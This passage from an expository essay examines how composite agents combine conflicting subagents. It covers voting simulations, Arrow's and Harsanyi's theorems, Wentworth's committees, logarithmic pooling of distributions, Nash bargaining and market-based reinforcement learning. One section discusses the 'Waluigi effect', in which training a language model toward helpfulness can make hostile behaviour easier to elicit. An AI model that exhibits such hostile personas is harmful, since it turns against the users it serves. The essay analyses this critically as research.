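| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was guaranteed because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, each country is therefore exactly the kind of agent that the simpler model describes, and the remaining error comes from estimation and training. The result for median voting is more interesting because it was not guaranteed. The median vote behaved quite closely like the choice of one agent with this kind of utility.

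Under a random dictator, each country behaves in any single draw exactly like one agent, the citizen who won the lottery. But the next draw may produce a dictator with different preferences, so the country has no stable aims for the model to learn. The large errors are also partly due to chance, because even a perfect account of how citizens' preferences affect the average outcome could not predict who will win a lottery. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude only that a good translation is difficult to learn for this rule.

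The baseline is also easy to beat, since it ignores the interventions. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. The comparison between voting rules is therefore more informative than the figure of 95 per cent. The simulated conflicts were also mild. All the citizens had the same kind of utility function, with fairly similar parameters, and they voted on a single quantity. The discursive dilemma can arise only when a group votes on several connected questions, so it could not arise here. Median voting might do much worse in cases where the dilemma is possible.

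### Wholes and parts of the same type

Countries contain regions as well as citizens, and belong to alliances. A general theory of composite agents should be able to describe all these levels. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that we still lack the mathematics for this. His first requirement is that the objects at every level be of the same type. A theory that starts with agents who vote and ends with a "contract" doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent, so the same theory couldn't explain how several of these groups form a larger one.

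Kulveit also requires that the objects represent something like goals, and that the theory can describe real situations. For example, different levels might have different beliefs, or the whole might gain agency at the expense of its parts. The whole might also have goals about its parts, as when a corporation wants more loyal employees. He considers Cartesian Frames, an existing framework, a good attempt but better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. Another candidate is active inference, an attempt to express everything an agent does in terms of beliefs.

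List and Pettit do fairly well by the first of these standards. List's three conditions are the same for a person and a firm, and the procedures for combining judgements take sets of judgements and produce another set. But the resemblance is incomplete, because Pettit accepts that his groups have no perception or memory of their own and form only yes-or-no judgements, usually on a narrow range of subjects. Minsky's theory, whose parts are mindless, was never meant to meet this standard.

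Jørgensen and colleagues come closest. They use the same definition of an agent in the detailed and the simpler model, and every agent has a goal, so one could in principle go from countries to alliances in the same way as from citizens to countries. But the two models are alternative descriptions of the same events, and the one that treats the country as an agent leaves out its citizens. Describing a country that tries to make its citizens more loyal would require a single model with both, which the voting example does not provide.

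### Goals that explain nothing

Dennett's worry that we could call anything an agent, even a lectern, also has a mathematical version. If an agent values all outcomes equally, whatever it does is optimal, so every object counts as a perfectly rational agent with this goal. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but reply that describing an object this way yields no informative predictions, even though it yields no false ones.

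The requirement that an agent be non-trivial excludes objects that never change how they respond, such as the lectern, but it does not exclude everything it should. A loaded die whose bias shifts with the temperature behaves differently in different circumstances. Its behaviour is also "optimal" for an agent that values all outcomes equally, so the die meets the definition of a non-trivial agent with that goal.

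A better answer, used in the simulation, is to decide in advance what form the goal may take and then test the predictions on new interventions. Five countries with random dictators failed such a test, which shows that the claim that a group is one agent can be wrong. A reader's comment on *Hierarchical Agency* suggests a different safeguard, which is to count a decision as revealing a goal only if it is the single best option for some belief and some goal. This excludes the agent that values everything equally, because it never has a single best option.

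The comment applies this to two players who each toss a coin to choose heads or tails. Each player's decision makes sense individually if each fears that the other will anticipate a deliberate choice. But if one agent controlled both players and had nobody else to outwit, tossing both coins could never be better than choosing the best result, because the value of tossing them would be the average of the four possible results. The two players therefore do not form a single agent together.

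### What a behavioural test leaves out

Many philosophers would say that collective agency involves more than predictable behaviour. In Michael Bratman's account, which Pettit discusses, two people share an intention only if each intends that they act together, partly because the other does too, and both know this. The actor and critic do not meet these conditions, but Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that their definition captures everything philosophers mean by agency. Pettit thinks mutual awareness is not enough either, since the members of a group could all know that they follow a majority rule and still contradict themselves as a group.

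The test also does not explain how a group comes to act as a single agent. It describes the members after they have reached an equilibrium. Some learning systems never reach one because their strategies keep cycling. Jørgensen and colleagues leave to future work a theory of when collective agency will emerge.

The test ignores how the whole treats its parts, which is perhaps its most important omission for a mind whose parts conflict. If a country in the simulation had one permanent dictator, it would pass the test perfectly, because its pollution would always follow one person's preferences. The predictions would be just as accurate if the other citizens were miserable. Kulveit observes that some people seem to have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations, while he tries to make his own desires "trust the whole". He would like a theory that could express the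 idea of a whole being kind to its parts. A test that only compares predictions cannot do this, and it gives a ruthless dictatorship and a fair compromise the same score whenever both are equally predictable.

The test also leaves out consciousness. Even Pettit, who calls some groups persons, says his account is compatible with denying any kind of collective consciousness.

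## Can conflicting aims be combined into one set of preferences?

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, each simulated country behaved exactly like one agent because the procedure added up its citizens' utilities. Adding utilities requires numbers on a common scale, and we don't have those if we know only which outcomes each subagent prefers to which others.

### When only rankings are available

Suppose the woman at her desk is hungry as well as tired and behind with her application. Three subagents rank her options as follows.

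| Subagent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | finish | cook | bed |
| Sleep | bed | finish | cook |
| Hunger | cook | bed | finish |

Two of the three subagents prefer finishing the application to cooking, two prefer cooking to bed, and two prefer bed to finishing the application. If she acted on these majorities, she would leave the application for bed, get up to cook, and then leave the cooking to finish the application. Each subagent ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

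The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no procedure for combining preferences, whether majority voting or any other, can meet all the requirements listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. The procedure must produce an ordering, never a cycle, whatever coherent preferences the members have. If every member prefers one option to another, so must the group. No member may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. The group's comparison of two options must depend only on how the members compare those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

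A composite agent could still have consistent preferences if its parts never had the combinations of preferences that produce cycles. In the pollution simulation, for example, each citizen had a favourite level of pollution and liked other levels less the further they were from it. Majority preferences never cycle when individual preferences have this shape. But finishing, cooking and sleeping don't obviously lie on a single scale.

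Another way out is to give up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose each subagent gives two points to its best option, one to the middle one and none to the worst. All three options then tie on three points. If Sleep now decides that cooking is better than finishing, finishing drops to two points while bed keeps its three. Bed now ranks above finishing, although no subagent has changed how it ranks those two.

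This fault may be tolerable in a mind. The points are a crude measure of how strongly each subagent prefers one option to another, which the rankings leave out. Measuring that strength directly would be better.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

We can do this with gambles. Suppose Work likes finishing best, likes going straight to bed least, and puts one more hour of writing in between. We can give finishing a utility of 1 and going straight to bed a utility of 0. If Work is indifferent between the extra hour and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of finishing and a 60 per cent chance of going straight to bed, the extra hour has a utility of 0.4.

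John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a scale exists for any agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its comparisons must not form cycles. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains two further axioms. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others does not change which of them is better. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function.

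The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied this to groups. He assumed that every member satisfies the axioms and that the group does too. He also assumed a Pareto condition, which links the group to its members. In one common version, if a gamble is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

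U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

Here x is an outcome, uᵢ is the utility function of member i, and wᵢ is that member's weight. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) sketches a proof and notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led others to prove the theorem in various ways. In outline, if two gambles give every member the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes the group indifferent between them, so the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. For the group and for each member, the utility of an even gamble lies halfway between the utilities of its two prizes. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves these halfway points. The Pareto condition also rules out negative weights, which would make the group work against some of its members.

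Suppose Sleep values going to bed at 1, writing for one more hour at 0.7 and finishing at 0, while Work values them at 0, 0.4 and 1. If each has a weight of 0.5, bed and finishing both score 0.5 and the extra hour scores 0.55, so the woman writes for one more hour. If Work has a weight of 0.7 and Sleep 0.3, finishing scores 0.70, the extra hour 0.49 and bed 0.30, so she finishes. Changing the weights changes her combined preferences even though Sleep and Work each value the options as before.

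The theorem does not specify which weights to use. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes this point about agents who want to compromise, and it applies equally to subagents. The weights also mean little by themselves, because we could multiply all of Sleep's utilities by ten and divide its weight by ten without changing any choice. This problem did not arise with Dulberg's modules because the experimenters had put them all on the same scale, but nobody has done this for hunger and ambition.

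There is also a long dispute about whether these utilities measure well-being. Harsanyi offered his theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen thought it hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but has not connected these utilities with well-being. Greaves explains this objection in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, then defends Harsanyi against it. The dispute matters a great deal if we want to know whether a composite agent treats its parts well, and less if we only want to know what it will choose.

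The assumption that the whole satisfies independence is also questionable. With equal weights, finishing and going to bed are equally good, and so is tossing a coin to decide between them. But a whole that cared about fairness might prefer the coin because it gives both parts a chance. No weighted sum can express this preference, because the value of the gamble can't exceed the value of its better result.

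Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with Arrow's. It uses information about strength of preference that Arrow's procedures ignore, and it concerns one fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't show whether the weights would stay the same if a member's aims changed. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) proves a related result for rules that have to cover many possible sets of preferences. Harsanyi's theorem is also fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a whole that violates the Pareto condition only slightly still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

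Parts are harder to combine when they differ in patience. Suppose two parts have equal weights today, but one discounts rewards by half for each day of delay and the other by a tenth. Today, a reward due in ten days keeps about 0.001 of its value for the impatient part and 0.35 for the patient one. A plan made today therefore gives the patient part about 350 times as much influence over the tenth day. If the whole went back to equal weights when that day came, it might abandon the plan. To be consistent, it has to keep track of how long ago it started. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general result in its title. A "non-Markovian" reward depends on the past as well as the present state.

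### When the parts disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members and the group assign the same probabilities to events. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* points out that the theorem fails if they assign different probabilities.

For example, the woman could make a cup of coffee. If it keeps her awake to write, that is worth +1 to Work and −1 to Sleep. If its warmth soothes her to sleep instead, the values are reversed. Making no coffee is worth 0 to both. Work is 90 per cent sure the coffee will keep her awake, and Sleep is 90 per cent sure it will send her to sleep. Each therefore expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the coffee, so both favour making it.

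If the whole gives its two parts equal weights, their utilities cancel out whatever effect the coffee has. The whole must then be indifferent to coffee even though both parts want it, which violates the Pareto condition. Unequal weights could fix this case, but a bet with different stakes would bring the problem back.

The parts all want the coffee only because they disagree about what it will do. If they assigned the same probabilities to its effects, whatever those probabilities were, at most one of them would want it. This is a good reason to give up the Pareto condition here. The whole could first settle on one set of probabilities and then weigh its parts' aims, and it would sometimes overrule a unanimous wish that was based on a mistake. To do this, it would have to be able to distinguish its parts' beliefs from their aims.

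### A committee that acts only by unanimity

Harsanyi also assumed that the group can compare any two options. John Wentworth's forum post *Why Subagents?* describes what happens without this assumption. For example, a two-member committee sharing a pizza might accept a swap only if neither member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms.

| | Plain | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both toppings |
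|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni lover | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mushroom lover | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A member objects to any swap that would lower its utility. The committee will swap a plain pizza for pepperoni or mushroom, and either of these for a pizza with both. But the pepperoni lover objects to swapping pepperoni for mushroom, and the mushroom lover objects to the reverse, so between those two the committee keeps whichever it already has.

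This differs from indifference, since an indifferent agent would switch back and forth as long as switching had no downside. Economists call the committee's preferences incomplete. A weighted sum could not produce them, because equal weights would make the committee indifferent between the two toppings and unequal weights would give it a favourite.

Wentworth then argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles. Each member's utility is one dimension of a space, and the options are placed in this space so that the system prefers B to A exactly when B is higher than A for some members and lower for none. The smallest number of dimensions that makes this possible, called the order dimension, is the number of members the committee needs. The pizza example needs two. Any finite set of options needs finitely many members, but an infinite set might need infinitely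 many.

Such a whole can behave differently depending on how it reached its current state. If the woman is at her desk, she stays up because going to bed would make Work worse off, but if she is already in bed, she stays there because getting up would make Sleep worse off. Wentworth's own example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. The traveller can never exchange one for the other, so needs no preference between them.

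Markets are Wentworth's most important case. Each trader's wealth is part of the market's state, though it does not appear in the prices. Different sequences of trades can leave different traders rich, and the market may then hold different assets even if prices end up the same. Traders do not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between two distributions. Wentworth concludes that a market does not in general have a utility function, even though it is the standard example of a system that nobody can exploit.

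From this, Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour resembles a committee's choices, since people's choices also seem to depend on their history. One reader objected that people who say the mind has subagents usually mean that it really contains them, which incomplete preferences don't show. Wentworth replied that a committee structure can evolve more easily, because almost any change to a committee leaves its preferences free of cycles, whereas a change to some other design is likely to introduce cycles and so waste resources. But this is a conjecture, and there are simpler explanations for someone's failure to switch. For example, a single agent that found switching a nuisance might refuse the same swaps as the pizza committee.

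Wentworth at first claimed that incomplete preferences need not be wasteful, but he withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?*. Whether they are wasteful bears on whether such a committee would last. His original argument also leaves out uncertainty, and he described how to extend it to uncertainty as a wide-open question.

Economists have extended Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences between gambles. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, represent each member, and the group, by a set of utility functions instead of one. Such an agent prefers one gamble to another only if all its utility functions agree. The pizza committee would have two utility functions, one for each member. Under a Pareto condition, the group's utility functions are still weighted sums of its members', but there may be several sets of weights. *Agreement with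 reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) points out that these rules allow the group to leave out a utility function that every member accepts, and proposes a stronger Pareto condition that prevents this.

### Agents as probability distributions

The pizza committee guarantees that no swap leaves a member worse off. A further question is whether every member gains by belonging to the whole. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of this question, in which every agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of possible outcomes.

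Lee and colleagues take from active inference the idea that an agent predicts the outcomes it aims to bring about. An agent that likes cats, for example, would give a high probability to seeing itself stroke one. For a language model, the outcomes are the words or fragments of words that could come next, and the model acts by choosing one of them. The utility of an outcome for an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, known as the log score. They use this score because developers train language models to give high log probabilities to the text in their training data.

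To combine several agents, they add up the weighted log scores, as in Harsanyi's formula, and convert the sum back into probabilities. The result is the logarithmic pool:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here o is an outcome, the weights β add up to one, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The more obvious method, linear pooling, takes the weighted average of the probabilities, which amounts to having a random dictator, as in the pollution simulation. Under logarithmic pooling, however, any agent with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

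An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues call the difference the welfare gap:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The E on the left averages over outcomes drawn from the pool, and the other E averages over outcomes drawn from the agent's own distribution. A group is strictly unanimous if the difference is positive for every member.

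### When every part gains

Imagine two friends choosing between a beach, a lake and the mountains, who both strongly favour the lake. One gives the three places probabilities of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, and the other 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is about (0.041, 0.918, 0.041). The table compares these friends with a pair whose favourites differ, using natural logarithms.

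| One friend (the other is the mirror image) | Pool | Expected log score alone | Expected log score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) | (0.041, 0.918, 0.041) | −0.375 | −0.360 |
| (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.206, 0.587, 0.206) | −0.856 | −1.230 |

Both friends gain from pooling when they share a favourite, in this case the lake. For the friend who prefers the beach to the mountains, pooling makes the beach less likely. About half of the lost probability goes to the lake, which raises this friend's score by 0.0445, and the rest goes to the mountains, which lowers it by 0.0289. The net gain is 0.0156. The friends' disagreement about the beach and the mountains lowers both their scores, but their agreement about the lake raises them by more.

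The second pair also like the lake, and pooling raises its probability from 0.45 to 0.587. But the lake is each friend's second choice, so they lose a little even when probability moves there from their favourite. Most of the loss comes from probability moving to the place they like least.

No choice of weights would let both members of this pair gain. Both could gain only if the pool gave the lake a probability above about 0.945, but the highest it can give is 0.587, with equal weights. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can be incompatible in this way, with at least one member losing no matter which positive weights they choose.

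They also prove that when there are at least three outcomes, everyone in a group of any size can gain, whatever the weights, as long as no agent has all the weight. Their proof uses a more extreme version of the first pair of friends. Every agent is nearly certain of the same outcome, gives a small probability to a private favourite, and a far smaller one to everyone else's favourites. Pooling nearly eliminates the private favourites and brings the shared outcome even closer to certain.

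With only two outcomes, this is impossible. Suppose two agents give probabilities x₁ and x₂ to the first outcome, and the pool gives it x. Each welfare gap is then

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

so an agent gains only if the pool moves further towards the outcome it already favours. But x always lies between x₁ and x₂. If the agents favour different outcomes, the pool moves towards the middle and both lose. If both favour the same outcome, the more moderate one gains and the more extreme one loses. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and equal weights, for example, x is about 0.79. The moderate agent gains 0.075 and the extreme one loses 0.250.

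Linear pooling cannot make everyone better off either, however many outcomes there are. The average of different distributions is more spread out than they are on average, so the weighted sum of the welfare gaps is negative and at least one agent must end up worse off. For the friends who agree on the lake, the linear pool is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and each friend's score falls from −0.375 to −0.417.

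### Does the log score measure welfare?

The welfare gap can also be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the pool is from the agent's own distribution. The divergence is never negative, so an agent can gain only if the pool is more certain than the agent was. This makes it doubtful that the gap measures the benefit of cooperation. If the friends who agree on the lake simply went there every time, each would score log 0.90, or −0.105. That is much better than −0.360, and either of them could do it alone.

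One of the paper's proofs pools an agent with an exaggerated version of itself, which has the same favourite outcome but gives it a higher probability. Strangely, the original agent always benefits, unless it treats all outcomes alike. For example, someone who mildly prefers tea would become better off by joining a tea fanatic, even though joining only changes how often they drink tea. That might be right if the original probabilities reflected a failure to pursue the best outcome, but it would be wrong if they reflected a taste for variety.

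The log score also makes predictions and preferences the same thing. Someone who gloomily expects rain would count as better off whenever it rained. Training a language model does reward accurate predictions, but the reward depends on the whole network's output, so it doesn't show that anything is good for a part of the network. The objection resembles Sen's complaint against Harsanyi that a number can describe choices well without measuring anyone's welfare. Treating predictions as preferences also prevents the theory from separating a conflict of beliefs from a conflict of aims, though the coffee example suggests that a whole would sometimes need to tell them apart.

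The general form of the theory does keep welfare separate from probability, but then it is almost too easy for everyone to gain. Lee and colleagues give an example that can be illustrated with three agents and three outcomes. Each agent gives its own outcome a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05, yet values only the next agent's outcome. Pooling makes all three outcomes equally likely, which raises the probability of the outcome each agent values from 0.05 to about 0.33. The agents gain because their original distributions gave so little probability to the outcomes they valued.

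### Parts that have parts

In this theory, the whole is the same type of object as its parts, an advantage Kulveit asked for. A pool of distributions is itself a distribution, so it can join a larger pool. Replacing an agent with subagents that split its weight and pool to the same distribution leaves the larger pool unchanged.

But the subagents may fare differently from their parent. The friend with probabilities (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), who gained by pooling, could consist of two equally weighted subagents, one with probabilities of about (0.081, 0.916, 0.002) and the other with (0.068, 0.763, 0.169). The first subagent, which strongly dislikes the mountains, sees its expected score fall from −0.297 to −0.435, while the second's rises from −0.690 to −0.431. Lee and colleagues prove that one can always split a member of a unanimous group so that one of the resulting subagents loses, without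 changing what the group does. Whether a whole is good for all its parts therefore depends on how finely we divide it.

Subagents are also easy to find. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities is the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, with almost any weights. We can even choose some of the subagents beforehand. For example, an agent with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can be split into two equally weighted subagents, one with the opposite ranking, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the other with probabilities of about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05). As with Dennett's lectern, if every agent contains its own opponent, we learn nothing about how the agent works by finding one.

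Requiring every subagent to gain is restrictive. Lee and colleagues show that slightly altered copies of the whole cannot meet this requirement, because their weighted gains and losses cancel out to a first approximation. However, if a whole does have subagents that all gain, so does every sufficiently similar whole, though the subagents may have to change slightly too. The theorem does not establish how much the whole can change before this stops being true.

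### Strengthening a part can strengthen its opposite

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the rival of the heroic video game character Luigi. Some users of language models report that training a model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to elicit hostility. In the theory, Luigi is a benevolent subagent and Waluigi is one with opposing preferences.

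Suppose a developer increases Luigi's weight but limits how much the behaviour of the whole may change. For small changes in the weights,

log P′(o) − log P(o) ≈ Δβ₁v₁(o) + Δβ₂v₂(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

where P′ is the new pool, Δβᵢ is the change in a subagent's weight, and vᵢ(o) is how far its log score for an outcome is above its own average under the pool. If the limit is tighter than the change that Luigi's extra weight would cause by itself, something has to push back. Either subagents similar to Luigi lose weight, or opposed ones gain it. Imagine that Waluigi is the exact opposite of Luigi, that a third subagent is neutral, and that the behaviour of the whole may not change at all. If Luigi gains 0.1, Waluigi must also gain 0.1, and the neutral subagent must lose 0.2.

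In the theorem's simpler special case, Waluigi is the only opposed subagent and none of the others loses weight. According to the theorem, Waluigi must then gain weight if the limit is tight enough. But the weights always add up to one, so if Luigi gains weight and none of the others loses any, Waluigi must lose weight. The limit therefore can never be tight enough in this case for the conclusion to apply. The general result still holds because it allows other subagents to lose weight, but it shows only that strengthening Luigi can strengthen Waluigi. A developer could avoid this by taking Luigi's added weight from another benevolent subagent.

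The argument depends mostly on the limit on total change. Developers do often penalise large changes during training to preserve a model's abilities. Lee and colleagues also justify the limit as a way to preserve an arrangement in which every subagent gains. But their robustness theorem shows only that small changes preserve such an arrangement, and larger changes might too.

They then prove that, within the same limit, a developer can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more by bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by strengthening Luigi alone. This result is also an approximation for small changes. It compares the best adjustments available in the mathematical model, so it does not show that making a real system hostile first would be safe or useful.

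Lee and colleagues caution that their analysis does not identify a mechanism in any particular model. They use "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of a probability model. These components need not correspond to a circuit in a trained network or to anything a person could interpret. The paper's own result about finding subagents strongly supports this caution, because the same behaviour can be divided up in endlessly many ways, and a Waluigi that appears in one division may be missing from another.

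## How could the whole settle conflicts and change its priorities?

Harsanyi's theorem describes the preferences of a consistent whole, but it isn't a procedure for making decisions. Someone still has to choose how much weight each subagent gets and find out what each act is worth to each subagent. Other procedures need different information, and they can lead to different acts even when each subagent's aims stay the same.

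Suppose three subagents share one body, which can do A, B or C.

| Act | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

If the whole adds up the values, it does A. If it multiplies them, it does B. If the subagents vote, it does C, because two of the three prefer C to both alternatives.

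Multiplying the values comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, published in 1950. Each party compares an agreement with what it would get if there were none, and the solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × (u₃ − d₃)

Here uᵢ is the value of the agreement to party i, and dᵢ is the value of having no agreement, which is 0 for all three subagents. The product is small if anyone gains very little, so C scores zero despite having a majority. (Nash also allows agreements that involve chance. A one-in-six chance of A and otherwise B would raise the product from 27 to about 28.4, but the comparison here is between the three acts alone.)

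The subagents could also bid for control of the body in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If each subagent bids what its favourite act is worth to it, the bids are 9, 4 and 4. Subagent 1 wins, pays 4 and does A. It had no reason to bid less than 9, since it would still have paid 4 with a bid of 5 and would have lost with a bid of 3.

The usual argument for honest bidding assumes that losers don't care who wins, which is false when the bidders share a body. Subagent 2 gets 1 from A even if it loses, so it would gain only 3 by taking control from subagent 1. And if subagent 3 is about to win, subagent 2 will get C without paying anything. Subagents 2 and 3 may therefore each bid low in the hope that the other will pay.

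### Whose numbers count for how much?

If we halve all of subagent 1's numbers, its preferences stay exactly the same, even between gambles. For example, it still values a one-third chance of A as much as B. But the sums become 6.5 for A, 7.5 for B and 8 for C, so adding now leads to C. All the products halve, so B still has the largest, and voting still leads to C. Subagent 1 still wins the auction, with a bid of 4.5 against 4, though it would lose if we divided its original numbers by three.

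Adding therefore requires a common scale, which the subagents' separate preferences don't provide. One could give every subagent's best act a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0, which would make the sums 1 for A, 1.67 for B and 2 for C. But this assumes that every subagent has the same amount at stake, so a mild wish for music would count as much as a desperate need for water.

Nash's method needs no common scale, but its result depends on what happens without an agreement. If subagent 1 could get 2.5 by itself, its gain would be 6.5 from A and only 0.5 from B. The products of the gains would be 6.5 and 4.5, so the whole would do A. Subagent 1 would reject C, which is worse for it than no agreement. The method favours parties that would do well without an agreement. That makes sense for countries, which can leave treaty negotiations, but hunger cannot leave the body. For parts of a mind,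 "no agreement" might mean a stalemate, in which the woman at her desk neither writes nor sleeps, or falling back on habit, and the choice between these readings could change what the whole should do.

The whole also has to learn the values from subagents that may lie, though Dulberg's modules never had a reason to. If subagent 2 claims that C is worth 8 to it, the sum for C rises to 12 and the whole does C instead of A. Under Nash's method, subagent 1 could claim that B is worth nothing to it, which would leave A as the only option with a positive product.

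### Markets, auctions and votes

Richard Ngo, who worked with Lee and Kondor on the theory of pooled distributions, published a proposal in 2025 that centers on honesty. He argues that subagents should look for what economists call an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each subagent does best by following. A familiar example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

Ngo objects that a weighted sum can be both inflexible and fragile. Suppose two agents value cake in proportion to how much they get. If one has more weight, it gets all the cake. If their weights are equal, the whole is indifferent to how they share the cake, so even a tiny inducement could move all of it from one to the other. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. They also can't foresee every decision they will face, so Ngo thinks they should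 bargain over procedures instead of specific outcomes.

Critics can reply that the example is extreme. If each agent values half a cake at more than half the value of a whole one, maximising a sum with equal weights leads to sharing. More importantly, two agents that merge wouldn't want to miss an opportunity that benefits both, and if they share the same beliefs, the way to avoid missing one is to maximise a weighted sum. The reply is right about which outcomes are efficient, but it doesn't explain how to reach one when the parts can lie about their values or later refuse to cooperate, which is Ngo's main concern.

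Ngo proposes different procedures for beliefs, actions and values. For beliefs, he suggests prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as a probability. Work and Sleep, for example, could trade a contract that pays 1 if the application takes less than an hour to finish. Ngo prefers this to averaging subagents' predictions weighted by confidence, because subagents could manipulate an average. A market also lets subagents specialise, and profit when others' predictions contradict one another.

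He suggests using auctions to choose actions. A trader can profit from predicting just one aspect of a plan, but carrying out a plan requires coordinating all of it. If the woman combined half of her plan to write with half of her plan to sleep, she would fall asleep at her keyboard. An auction puts one plan in control. The winning subagent receives the resulting reward, so a rational subagent shouldn't bid more than it expects to earn.

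A market cannot settle bets about values, because no later event shows which values were right. Ngo therefore suggests voting, and favours drawing one ballot at random, a method Newberry and Ord had proposed for moral decisions. In the three-subagent example, this gives A a one-third chance and C a two-thirds chance. The expected value for each subagent is 3, the same as from B. If B were worth slightly more to each of them, all three would gain by agreeing to vote for it, so the method can encourage compromise. It also produces a probability for each outcome, and Ngo suggests judging plans by how closely their results match these probabilities.

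Ngo admits that subagents who can bargain over their votes have an incentive to begin with extreme positions so that others will offer them concessions. He also admits that a procedure built from several subagents might have no beliefs or goals of its own. He hopes that ideal bargainers would often converge on something like his combination of procedures, so that we could treat the market's prices as the whole's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. But he calls this a hypothesis, and the work "vague and tentative". *Richard Ngo*, a profile on the website of the research mentoring programme MATS, similarly describes him as still trying to develop intuitive concepts into seeds for a science.

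A further question is what the subagents would use as money. If they used the same money in the market and the auction, a subagent that got rich by predicting the weather could outbid the others to decide what to do that afternoon.

### Buying the right to act

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested a market for actions. Each of their learners can do only one thing, such as move left, and has to learn how much to bid for the chance to do it. They hold a second-price auction at every step. The winner acts, keeps any reward, and sells the resulting situation to the winner of the next auction. Its profit is

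reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step)

where γ is a number that makes later income count for less.

Suppose a robot has to open a door and then reach a goal worth 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Once the door is open, a learner that can reach the goal should bid 0.8. The learner that opens the door can expect to earn 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it should bid that amount. Neither learner needs to know the whole plan. Chang and colleagues prove that if every learner bids the total future reward its action makes possible, the highest bidder is always the right one to act. They also prove that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no learner can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs.

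One problem is that the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the only rival bid for the open door is 0.1, the learner that can reach the goal could bid 5 and still pay 0.1. The learner that opens the door would then receive 5 and greatly overvalue opening it. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Their system also has bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one learner and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first learner wins and pays 0, and the second would have to pay 100 to replace it, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

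To solve this, they give each learner a clone that can do the same thing. The two clones should value winning equally, so the highest and second-highest bids should match. In practice their bids vary at random, so the researchers also tried paying the seller only the second-highest bid. This version worked best in a test where the learners had to move along a chain of states and received a reward of 0.8 only at the end. Groups without clones failed to find the best policy.

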